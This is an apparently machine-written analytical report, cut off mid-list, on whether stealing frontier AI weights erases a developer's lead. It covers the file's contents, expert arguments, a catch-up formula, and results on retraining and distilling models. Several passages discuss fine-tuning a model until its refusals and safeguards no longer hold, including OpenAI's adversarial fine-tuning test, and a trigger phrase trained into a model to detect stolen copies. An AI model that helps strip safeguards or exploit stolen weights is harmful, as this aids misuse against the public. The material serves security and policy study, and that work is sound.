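# Does a stolen frontier checkpoint erase an AI developer's lead or transfer only one snapshot?

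## What a stolen checkpoint is and what a developer's lead consists of

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Together with the model's architecture (the plan by which a computer combines them), the weights determine what the model does. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in development. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, whether or not its developer has released it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend enormous sums building one, but the result is a file, and somebody who copies it has a working model without doing the work needed to create it.

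People who write about AI security disagree about whether stealing a frontier checkpoint erases the developer's lead. Some say the thief and the developer are then level. Others answer that the thief has one model, while the developer still has its chips, its researchers and whatever it is training next. Which view is right depends on what goes into a frontier model and how much of that the stolen file contains.

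### How a frontier model comes about

Well before the main training run, researchers train small models to find out which architecture, data mixture and settings work best, and much of what they try fails. This stage is easy to overlook because the published cost of a model may leave it out. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a now-famous $5.6 million in computing costs for its model V3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, points out that this figure covers only the final run, not the earlier research and experiments.

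The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce a base model. They first collect training data, largely from the internet, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but still needs refining for use.

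Developers do that shaping in post-training, when they train the base model further on selected examples and reward it for good answers. Sometimes people judge the answers, but software can often check them in mathematics and programming. Since early 2025, a growing share of progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Earlier gains came mainly from larger models and longer pretraining. Assembling the chips, data and specialists to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

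The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Most frontier developers sell access to the system and keep the weights on their own servers. A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or use a new model internally before customers see it.

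Developers save checkpoints throughout a model's development, so a stolen checkpoint could be a raw base model, the version customers already use, or an unannounced model. After release, developers keep fine-tuning their models and connecting them to new sources of information, but the stolen copy gets none of these updates.

### What the file holds and what it lacks

A weight file for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. The file stores the weights in tensors, which are grids of numbers of various sizes. According to one answer in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the file will at least show the list of tensors and their sizes, and probably a useful name for each. Some files also include details of the architecture.

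Someone who has the file can therefore work out a good deal about how the model is built, but less about how it was developed. Banerjee, in the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, writes that the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". He allows for exceptions. If a company had trained the model on internal documents, for example, a thief might get trade secrets out of the model by asking it questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create them.

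The following things are not in the file:

- The training code, meaning the software that ran pretraining and post-training and kept thousands of chips working together.
- The training data. The weights bear the marks of the data, and a model can sometimes repeat passages from it, but the collection itself stays with the developer.
- The records of experiments. These include the failures, which save a research team from trying the same dead ends again.
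- The tools that run the model at scale. A model this large has to be spread over many chips and has to answer many users at once, and agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) need further software around the model.
- The staff, who know why the developer did things one way and not another.

A thief may already have some of these, or good substitutes for them. A large AI company that stole a competitor's weights would be in a very different position from a criminal gang that did the same. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, distinguishes weights, which anyone can copy anywhere and nobody can easily recall, from the computing capacity, data, people and established ways of working needed to use them effectively.

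### What a thief can do with the weights

The most obvious use of a stolen model is to run it. Running a trained model, for example to plan a trip, is called inference, and the computing capacity this takes is inference compute. Models that reason step by step before they answer need more of it, so the same file may produce better work for an owner with more chips. A lack of chips also limits what a thief can earn. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, since it has neither the hardware nor the economies of scale.

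The thief can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to alter or add to what it does. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiology images so that it reads scans better. A thief might fine-tune a stolen model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Either job is far smaller than pretraining a model from scratch.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned smaller models on solutions written by its large reasoning model, R1. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, a rival can attempt it as a paying customer, without stealing the weights. The developer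 can close a customer's account, but it cannot cut off a rival that has the weights.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes models better, or cheaper to train or run. The standard example is the transformer, an architecture now behind most leading models, which lets a model work out which words in a sentence matter most for its meaning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the theft of an insight with the theft of weights. A rival that had learned how to train models on human ratings of their answers before anyone published the method would have had no new model to run that day, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Someone who steals a weight file can use the model at once, but has not thereby learned to build the next one. A stolen method is of little use to a group that lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply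 it.

### The three parts of a lead

When people say that one AI developer is "ahead", they usually mean that it has the better model. A lead also has two other parts, which tend to accompany the better model but don't always.

One part of a developer's lead is its capacity to run the model. If two companies have identical weights, the one that can run ten times as many copies, whether for customers or for its own research, is stronger.

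The other part of a developer's lead is the pace of improvement, which depends on chips for training and experiments, on staff, and on a growing stock of algorithmic insights. By one estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, such insights halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company that stopped improving its methods while its competitors kept up that rate would need nearly three times their computing power after one year to get the same result.

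An example with invented figures shows how theft can affect one part of a lead and not the others. A developer has just finished the fifth generation of its model. Its rival is on the third generation, has a tenth as many chips and takes twice as long to develop each generation. The rival then steals the developer's fifth-generation model.

| | Developer | Rival before the theft | Rival after the theft |
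|---|---|---|---|
| Best model held | Generation 5 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 |
| Copies it can run at once | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time needed for each new generation | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |

The theft has saved the rival the two years it would have needed to get from the third generation to the fifth on its own. Six months later, the developer finishes its sixth generation and is ahead again. The rival takes another six months to reach the sixth generation, and by then the developer has its seventh. The theft therefore wiped out a two-year advantage, but the developer had a lead again within half a year.

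The example assumes, for simplicity, that the rival can use the file from the first day, learns nothing from it that would speed up its own work, and never steals again. If the stolen model could do AI research well, the bottom row of the table would change as well.

### The two claims

The first claim, the level claim, is that stealing the leading model's weights brings a rival level with the developer. If so, a developer that assumes theft must also assume that it has no lead to protect or use.

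Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the sharpest claim that theft erases a developer's lead in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that an adversary could match trillions of dollars and decades of work by stealing one file. He worried most about the theft of a model able to automate AI research, after which "any lead the US had would vanish". He conceded that this was not true of every model, since GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights in a chip's memory, goes further and applies the claim to ordinary business. It states that for many providers the trained model is the whole product, and that a competitor that obtains it eliminates their advantage entirely. People who don't make this claim also worry about theft. For *AI Security Priorities*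 (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues had leaders from industry, government and civil society rank the most important tasks in AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets came first.

According to the snapshot claim, a thief gets one model as it stood on the day it was copied, and that model starts to fall behind at once because the developer keeps building better ones. Much of the reasoning for this comes from Banerjee, who argues that a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights alone and may lack the chips to compete. But he also notes that if a company's unreleased model made its research five times faster, a thief could use that model to speed up their own research.

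On both views, the thief gets the developer's best model, or something close to it. The views differ on whether that is enough to make the thief and the developer equal, and for how long.

### Why a developer needs to know

A developer can use its lead for safety as well as profit. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend several of those months testing a new model, or researching how to keep such models under control, without falling behind. Some AI safety plans depend on this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out strategies for the danger that AI systems come to pursue aims their developers never intended. In his Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead and uses that time to work on the danger. A later version of the plan, in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, allows for a lead of one to twelve months.

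If a theft has already brought a rival level, there are no such months, and a company that pauses may be overtaken. A company that wrongly believes its lead is gone makes the opposite mistake by rushing and skipping precautions it had time to take. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of a month or two leaves none.

The developer may have to make this decision without knowing whether anyone has stolen its model. Banerjee describes how a company could recognise a stolen copy by training the model in advance to react to a secret phrase, then trying that phrase on the suspect system. The test works only if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, so it would not detect a government using the model in secret. Some people in the industry assume theft without waiting for proof. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor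 Marc Andreessen as saying that he assumed China was already downloading the American labs' research and code every night.

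## The arguments on both sides and the arithmetic behind them

Dave Banerjee and Ryan Greenblatt both think a determined state might well steal frontier weights, but they disagree about how much a competitor would gain. Banerjee thinks the weights alone would do little for a rival's research. Greenblatt expects theft to leave the competitors about equal in everything except chips and skill at using AI.

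### Banerjee: the weights teach little

If Banerjee is right that the file reveals little beyond the architecture, a thief is not much closer to building the next model. He is also doubtful about the money. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the buyer could get something nearly as good for free. A thief who sold access to the public would fare no better, since the developer could respond by releasing its best model and could run it more cheaply. (Corporate bureaucracy might slow that response down, he adds in a footnote.)

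He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, and says online learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after the main training is over, could have the same effect. A commenter on the post objected that current models can't explain how their makers trained them, because that information isn't in the training data. That seems right for a model trained on public text, but less so for one trained on the company's own code and research notes.

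The other exception is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, which a thief could use without having to learn anything from it. He writes that stealing a model that made research five times faster would make it "dramatically easier" for a country that was behind to overtake the leader.

Banerjee also remarks, in brackets, that an attacker who can steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. Weights alone may teach a thief little, as he argues, but that matters much less in practice if the thief also has those secrets.

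### Greenblatt: the important models will probably get out

DeepSeek's releases persuaded some people that China was closer to the United States in AI than they had thought. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt argues that if very powerful AI arrives soon, the quality of China's own AI industry matters less than it seems, because American companies' security would be too weak and China would probably steal both their models and their algorithmic secrets. He expects the United States would do the same to a Chinese company that was ahead and kept its models closed.

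He divides future AI into three stages and judges the security of each on a five-level scale that RAND drew up, on which level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states:

- AI that makes the labour in AI research ten times faster. He expects security of level 3 at best, so any state that wanted the model could easily take it.
- AI that outperforms top human experts. Security may have reached level 4, but he calls the model "still pretty doable to steal" and thinks a theft is likely.
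- AI far beyond human ability. By then he expects security to hold, partly because AI systems will have helped to improve it, although thieves may also be trying harder than ever before.

If Greenblatt is right about the two earlier stages, several countries will hold models that can replace human experts. The differences between these countries will then come mainly from computing capacity, adaptation time (how long a thief needs before it can use the model productively) and how well each country uses the model. Greenblatt thinks computing capacity matters most because the AI systems can help with the other two. He concludes that export controls need to cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

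Banerjee and Greenblatt disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what the thief has taken. Banerjee considers the value of the weights alone, while Greenblatt assumes the thief also has the secrets. Both see a shortage of chips as the thief's main handicap, and both care most about a model that can do AI research. Neither estimates how fast a rival could keep improving on what it stole.

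Know-how also leaks differently from weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so no thief can copy them all as one file, but a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass one on. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks it would cost too much to protect most of them and would protect the weights instead. He argues that secrets are valuable only because people use them on computing hardware to make better weights or get more out of existing ones, and that "it does matter who has the most capable weights". If he is right that secrets leak anyway, a rival may already have much of the know-how before it steals a model. The theft would then mainly give it weights it couldn't afford to train.

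### How long the gap stays closed

A small calculation with round numbers, constructed for this report, helps show what the two sides disagree about. It is not a forecast, and neither Banerjee nor Greenblatt proposed it.

Four quantities go into it:

- *L* is the lag before the theft, in months.
- *a* is the age of the stolen checkpoint, counted as how many months it is behind the developer's best model on the day of the theft.
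- *d* is the adaptation time in months.
- *r* is the relative pace: the rival's speed of progress when it builds on the stolen model, divided by the developer's speed.

On the day of the theft, the stolen copy is *a* months behind. The rival spends *d* months getting it to work, and meanwhile the developer moves another *d* months ahead. The rival therefore starts to use the model with a lag of *a* + *d*. From then on, in every month that passes, the developer makes one month of progress and the rival makes *r* months, so the gap widens by 1 − *r*. At month *t* after the theft, for any *t* from *d* onward:

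lag = *a* + *d* + (1 − *r*)(*t* − *d*)

The lag stops growing when it gets back to *L*. The rival's own research programme was *L* months behind before the theft and, by assumption, has kept going at that distance. Once the work based on the stolen model falls further behind than that, the rival's own models are better and it can drop the stolen one. Setting the lag equal to *L* gives the month in which this happens:

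*t* = *d* + (*L* − *a* − *d*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose that the rival was seven months behind, that the checkpoint was one month old, and that adaptation took another month. The lag drops from seven months to two. What happens next depends on *r*:

| Relative pace *r* | Lag at month 1 | Lag at month 6 | Lag at month 11 | Back to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 7 | Month 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 | Month 11 |
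| 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Month 26 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Never |

The row for *r* = 0 shows Banerjee's argument in its purest form. The rival can use the stolen model but can't build on it, and after half a year its own research has caught up with the stolen copy. At *r* = 1 the theft permanently closes most of the gap, but the rival stays two months behind. To catch up, it has to progress faster than the developer. At *r* = 1.25, for example, it would catch up in month 9. So the strong version of the level claim, that the lead vanishes entirely, holds only if the stolen checkpoint is fresh and works almost at once, or if the rival improves it faster than the developer does.

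For a rival that starts seven months behind, the dispute is mostly about *r*, because changes in the other quantities matter less. If adaptation takes two months instead of one, the lag falls to three months instead of two, and at *r* = 0.5 it returns to seven months in month 10 instead of month 11. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 postpones that return by 15 months.

### The starting lag, the age of the copy and the time to adapt it

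The seven-month value for *L* comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In a newer Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The two comparisons cover different groups of models, but four months may now be the better estimate for a strong follower. With *L* = 4 and the other values unchanged, theft would halve the lag instead of cutting it by more than two thirds. At *r* = 0.5, the rival's lag would return to four months in month 5.

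In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the interviewer asked Nevo, the director of a research centre at RAND, whether stolen weights lose their value because better models soon replace them. Nevo agreed that this matters in a competition between countries, but said that theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. By the arithmetic above, a theft can initially gain at most *L* − *a* − *d*, which is five months for the rival in the table. Only a thief that was years behind could gain years. A country with no serious AI industry might be that far behind, though it would probably also need longer to get the model working.

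*L* also depends on which lag people measure. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had what the follower has now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now). The formula uses the backward-looking gap. When the follower is slower, the forward-looking gap is longer. For example, a rival two months behind that works at half the developer's pace needs four months to reach the developer's present level.

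Evidence on *a* comes mostly from the dates when companies finish, use and release their models, but the record is patchy because companies rarely announce when they start using a model internally. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though the two versions may not have been the same. If they were, Anthropic had six weeks to improve on the model before launch. For a thief who took it on launch day, *a* would be zero if Anthropic had nothing better by then, and more than zero if it did. A thief inside the company's research network might have been able to take any better model instead. Published lags cover only released models, but a developer's real lead also includes what it has not released. Taking *L* from public releases and *a* from internal models therefore mixes two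 measures and will understate how far behind the rival was to begin with.

The uncertainty about *d* is much wider if the thief has only the weights. One answer in *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* gives an estimate of anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years to get them working, depending on how many new ideas went into the architecture. The writer adds that getting Google's open model Gemma to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. The upper figure is one person's guess, and the same writer calls the scenario unrealistic, because anyone who could take the weights could probably also take some of the code, and the architecture would then not be very hard to work out. An adaptation time of one month is therefore reasonable for an experienced AI company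 that has some of the code, but far too short for a criminal group that has only the weights.

Better evidence on *d* comes from experiments where researchers run and retrain models from their weights, and from cases where outsiders obtained a model and had to make it work. Greenblatt took DeepSeek's success as a sign that Chinese companies would adapt a stolen model quickly. He also expects *d* to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

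### Why a follower might slow down near the frontier

A rival that stays seven months behind for years is improving as fast as the leader, but it may be keeping up by copying, which gets harder as the gap closes. So we can't infer from the steady lag that *r* is about 1, or that the lag would stay at two months if a theft cut it that far.

*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) models this process for whole countries. Discoveries in the leading economies drive long-run growth. Followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing, but only over a certain range. As they use up what is easy to copy, the cost of copying tends to rise and their growth slows. An AI company that is seven months behind can see which products worked, read what others have published about them and train on their answers. When it is two months behind, it has far less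 of this material and must find out more for itself.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to an already achieved level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, for pretraining alone, was a factor of three a year. At the new rates, the computing power needed to match an existing model falls to a tenth in roughly seven to ten months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training capacity would have to wait about that long before it could match the leader's last model, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI measured. At the older rate, the wait would be about two years. The new estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used a lot of computing power for what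 they could do, so the match with Epoch AI's figure may be partly luck. Still, it suggests how a company with less computing power can stay a steady distance behind the leader without being able to pass it. Stealing a model would let that company skip one wait, but it would face another for the next model unless the theft also made that one cheaper to build.

The illustration can include this effect if *r* equals the rival's current lag in months divided by seven, so that *r* is 1 when the rival is seven months behind and falls as the gap narrows. Just after adapting the stolen model, with a lag of two months, the rival works at less than a third of the developer's pace, and it speeds up as it falls further behind. By month 6 it has lost half of what it gained and is 4.5 months behind. After a year the lag is about six months. In this version the lag never quite returns to seven months, but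 most of the benefit is gone within the year, even though the rival matched the developer's pace before the theft.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing capacity. It considers whether they could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could take them past the frontier, and richer companies can do more of that because they can run more experiments. The leaders can also copy, since they read their competitors' papers. Training on a stronger model's outputs probably reduces the disadvantage several-fold but doesn't remove it. Even a company that learned a new method on the day a rival's model came out would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

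A thief faces that delay too, so the smooth lines in the illustration are a simplification. Fine-tuning might improve the stolen model within weeks, but a successor trained from scratch would arrive all at once, after the lag had grown for months.

Anthropic likewise says that Chinese companies are short of computing capacity and have stayed close by getting around export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping both practices, but its account fits the idea that much of the followers' speed comes from imitation.

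The trend lines that scaling01 fitted to Epoch AI's capability index give a rough estimate of *r* without any known theft. The Chinese company Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, against 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Dividing Moonshot's rate by the leader's gives an *r* of 0.97 if OpenAI is the leader and 0.55 if Anthropic is. In the worked example, the gap stays nearly closed for many years at the higher value and reopens in a year at the lower one. The trend lines are based on too few models to show which value is right. They also describe a follower several months behind, so they don't show how fast it would advance from two months behind.

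The rival's *r* might stay high after a theft if secrets keep leaking, because it can copy work in progress instead of waiting for finished products. Its own researchers may also be good, and with the weights they can train on the model's outputs as much as their chips allow. Banerjee's exception for a model that speeds up research also applies. If such a model makes only the developer's research five times faster, a rival that used to keep pace drops to an *r* of 0.2. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American project's weights at this kind of moment. Stealing the model gives the rival the same help, though it can run fewer copies. Epoch AI expects the advantage of running more copies to become important within a few years, which would push *r* down again for a rival with fewer chips.

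No single measurement will settle *r*, because it depends on so many things. Relevant evidence includes spending on chips and staff, how quickly companies have matched each other's models, how countries that stole earlier technologies fared, and forecasts of how much AI will speed up its own development.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes only the best model each side holds and leaves out how many copies each can run. Greenblatt expects the number of copies to be the main difference once the important models have leaked. scaling01 makes the same point about a race or a war between the United States and China, arguing that a country with a million of the newest chips can run more copies of a model, and run them faster, than one with older hardware.

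The calculation also assumes a single theft, but a rival that got in once may get in again and start over from a newer checkpoint.

Finally, the developer may react if it discovers the theft. Banerjee points out that companies would tighten their security, so that an attacker might have only "one chance", and that it would be a waste to use it on a model of little help in research, though he also says he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances. Tighter security also slows research if fewer employees can see the weights or discuss one another's results. Brundage thinks a company with close competitors could not accept a measure that cut the speed of its research by, say, half. In the calculation, halving the developer's speed would double *r*, so a rival that had been working at half the developer's pace would now keep up with it.

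## Experiments on running, retraining and distilling a model from its weights

AI companies experiment on their own models, and on open-weight ones, to find out how much further training can add or how much a small model can learn from a large one. A thief would do the same things with a stolen model, so the results help to estimate adaptation time and the rival's relative pace, even though hardly any of this work is about theft.

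### Running the model

A thief with only the weight file must rebuild the program that uses it. The list of tensors provides much of the information needed. One large table normally has a row for each item in the model's vocabulary, so its shape shows the vocabulary size and the network's width. If the same group of tensors appears 80 times, the network probably has 80 layers.

Other parts of the design don't appear on the list because they contain no learned numbers. An example is the activation function, a simple formula that the network applies to the numbers passing through each layer. A contributor to *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* suggests trying the standard functions one by one and keeping whichever gives the best test results, which should be quick if every layer uses the same one. But the contributor doubts that anyone could work out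 a whole frontier model by brute force, because it has too many tensors.

A wrong guess may also be hard to notice. The same contributor calls language models "weirdly resilient", so a copy with a wrong part might still work, but less well. If the model is on sale, the thief can compare the copy's test scores with the published ones, but this check isn't possible for an unreleased model. These are forum opinions, not measurements.

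The memory needed to run a stolen model is easier to estimate. A model with 1.5 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up three terabytes. To run it at a useful speed, AI chips (also called accelerators) have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. The thief would need at least 11 chips with 288 gigabytes each (3,000 ÷ 288 = 10.4), or 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each. These are minimums because the chips also need working memory for the text they are processing, which grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two, usually with a small loss of quality, would lower the minimum to six of the larger chips or 19 of the smaller ones.

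One copy is cheap enough for a medium-sized company to run. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) put the rental price of an H800, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, at $2 an hour. At that price, the 38 chips needed for one copy cost $76 an hour, or about $670,000 a year if they run continuously. Ten thousand copies would take 380,000 chips and cost about $6.7 billion a year, and a thief might not find that many chips at any price. A single copy can serve many users at once, so a small group could do a lot with a few copies. Selling the model to the public, or running a large workforce of AI agents on research, would take many more.

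A shortage of chips can also make each answer worse by limiting the computing available for it. On a set of mathematics competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8% of them. OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Running R1 64 times on each problem and taking the most common answer raised its score on another contest from 79.8% to 86.7%, a modest gain for 64 times the computing. OpenAI researchers found no improvement when they tried the same kind of voting on biology questions.

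### Training it further

What a thief could gain from further training depends heavily on how much training the developer has already done. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments, one on a raw base model and one on a nearly finished model.

DeepSeek began with its base model V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning. In this method the model attempts problems, software marks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm compared the reward *r* for each answer with the rewards for the whole group:

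*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm pushes the model towards the right ones. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes answers correctly.

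V3-Base was good enough for the training to work. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training used 512 chips for a little over eight days, which cost $202,000 in rental. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero, then used a longer process with several stages to make R1, which wrote more readable answers and scored 79.8%. Chip rental for the whole project, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. The $294,000 leaves out staff and the trial runs on a smaller model.

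DeepSeek also gave a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, a similarly long course of reinforcement learning. It reached only 47.0% on AIME, 31 points below the larger model. The two starting models differ in more than size, but the gap gives some idea of how much a stronger checkpoint helps a team that already knows the method. In early trials with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, DeepSeek got no meaningful gains because the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-weight model that specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3%, against 7.9% for its ordinary chat version. So a thief may learn little about research from stolen weights, as Banerjee argues, and still get far more out of the research it can already do.

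The gains were largest in mathematics and programming contests, where software can mark an answer in moments. They were smaller in software engineering. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model V3, which comes from the same base, resolved 42.0% of a set of real software problems, and R1 resolved 49.2%. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to having little reinforcement learning data for software engineering. A thief that wanted a better AI researcher would need to build training tasks for research, which are slower and harder to mark.

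OpenAI's experiment started from a model with much less room for improvement. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, the company wanted to know how dangerous a capable misuser could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly finished checkpoint further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools. They imagined an adversary who, like many possible thieves, had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

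Scores on several biology tests rose substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and became better at searching the web. It still scored below o3, a model OpenAI was then selling, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and it led by only one point on that test. The two models scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. Further training barely helped in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Training on another model's successful solutions and choosing the best of several attempts each added at most four percentage points.

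Wallace and colleagues report that most of the model's failures on cybersecurity tasks had little to do with security. It managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. They argue that a few hundred security exercises made little difference because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on these general skills.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI had an interest in finding the model safe because it wanted to release it. Wallace and colleagues also say that a determined adversary might get further, because their own training data was small and incomplete, their agent software was simple, and they did no additional pretraining.

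They left out one risk that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems. They thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in this respect and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that much. If the same is true of stronger models, a thief can't make a model that is poor at AI research good at it with a little fine-tuning, so the model would need to have most of that ability when it is stolen. Both Banerjee and Greenblatt worry most about a model that already has it.

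*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. It also concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. So a thief can change a stolen model's behavior much more easily than add to its knowledge.

A thief that takes a raw base model may therefore improve it greatly for a few hundred thousand dollars. But the developer has usually done the same training already, so much of this improvement is only catching up. A thief that takes the finished model starts closer to the developer but has less to gain from cheap training. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that fine-tuning alone could keep a rival improving quickly for long.

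### Training another model on its answers

Distillation can give a thief a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and it can move some of the stolen model's abilities into a model the thief built and understands. The thief only has to get the stolen model running, not work out how to train it.

DeepSeek did this with R1. The company assembled about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems that it had checked and filtered. Most of the rest came from the process it had used for V3. It then fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on the text. The results for the Qwen models fall steadily with size:

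| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
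| Qwen with reinforcement learning, no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

MATH-500 contains competition math problems, GPQA Diamond contains very hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. A model with 7 billion weights scores close to R1 on MATH-500 but 22 points below it on GPQA Diamond, where the smallest model scores not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

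The student with 32 billion weights kept most of the teacher's ability. At two bytes per weight, it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1 would need 17 such chips. The student also scored 26 points higher on AIME than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone, so copying a stronger model worked much better for a small model than training without one.

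Larger students didn't always score higher. One based on Meta's Llama, with 70 billion weights, did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion. DeepSeek gave the students no reinforcement learning after distillation but expected that it would have raised their scores substantially, so the table probably understates what a thief who added this step could achieve. Still, every student in the table scored below its teacher on every test, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human ability may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

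Epoch AI expects distillation to reduce computing several-fold for students that have to keep a broad range of abilities, but this is a weak guess. Results from the R1 students suggest several-fold savings in pretraining when measured on GPQA Diamond but more than hundredfold savings on MATH, so neither figure can represent distillation in general. Epoch AI also points to Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its development, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI also considers OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they come from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, but the mini models do considerably worse on some other tests.

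These clues measure different things (pretraining computation, amount of text and number of weights), which is one reason to treat the estimate as a rough guess. Epoch AI adds four caveats:

- Very small students lose too much. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.
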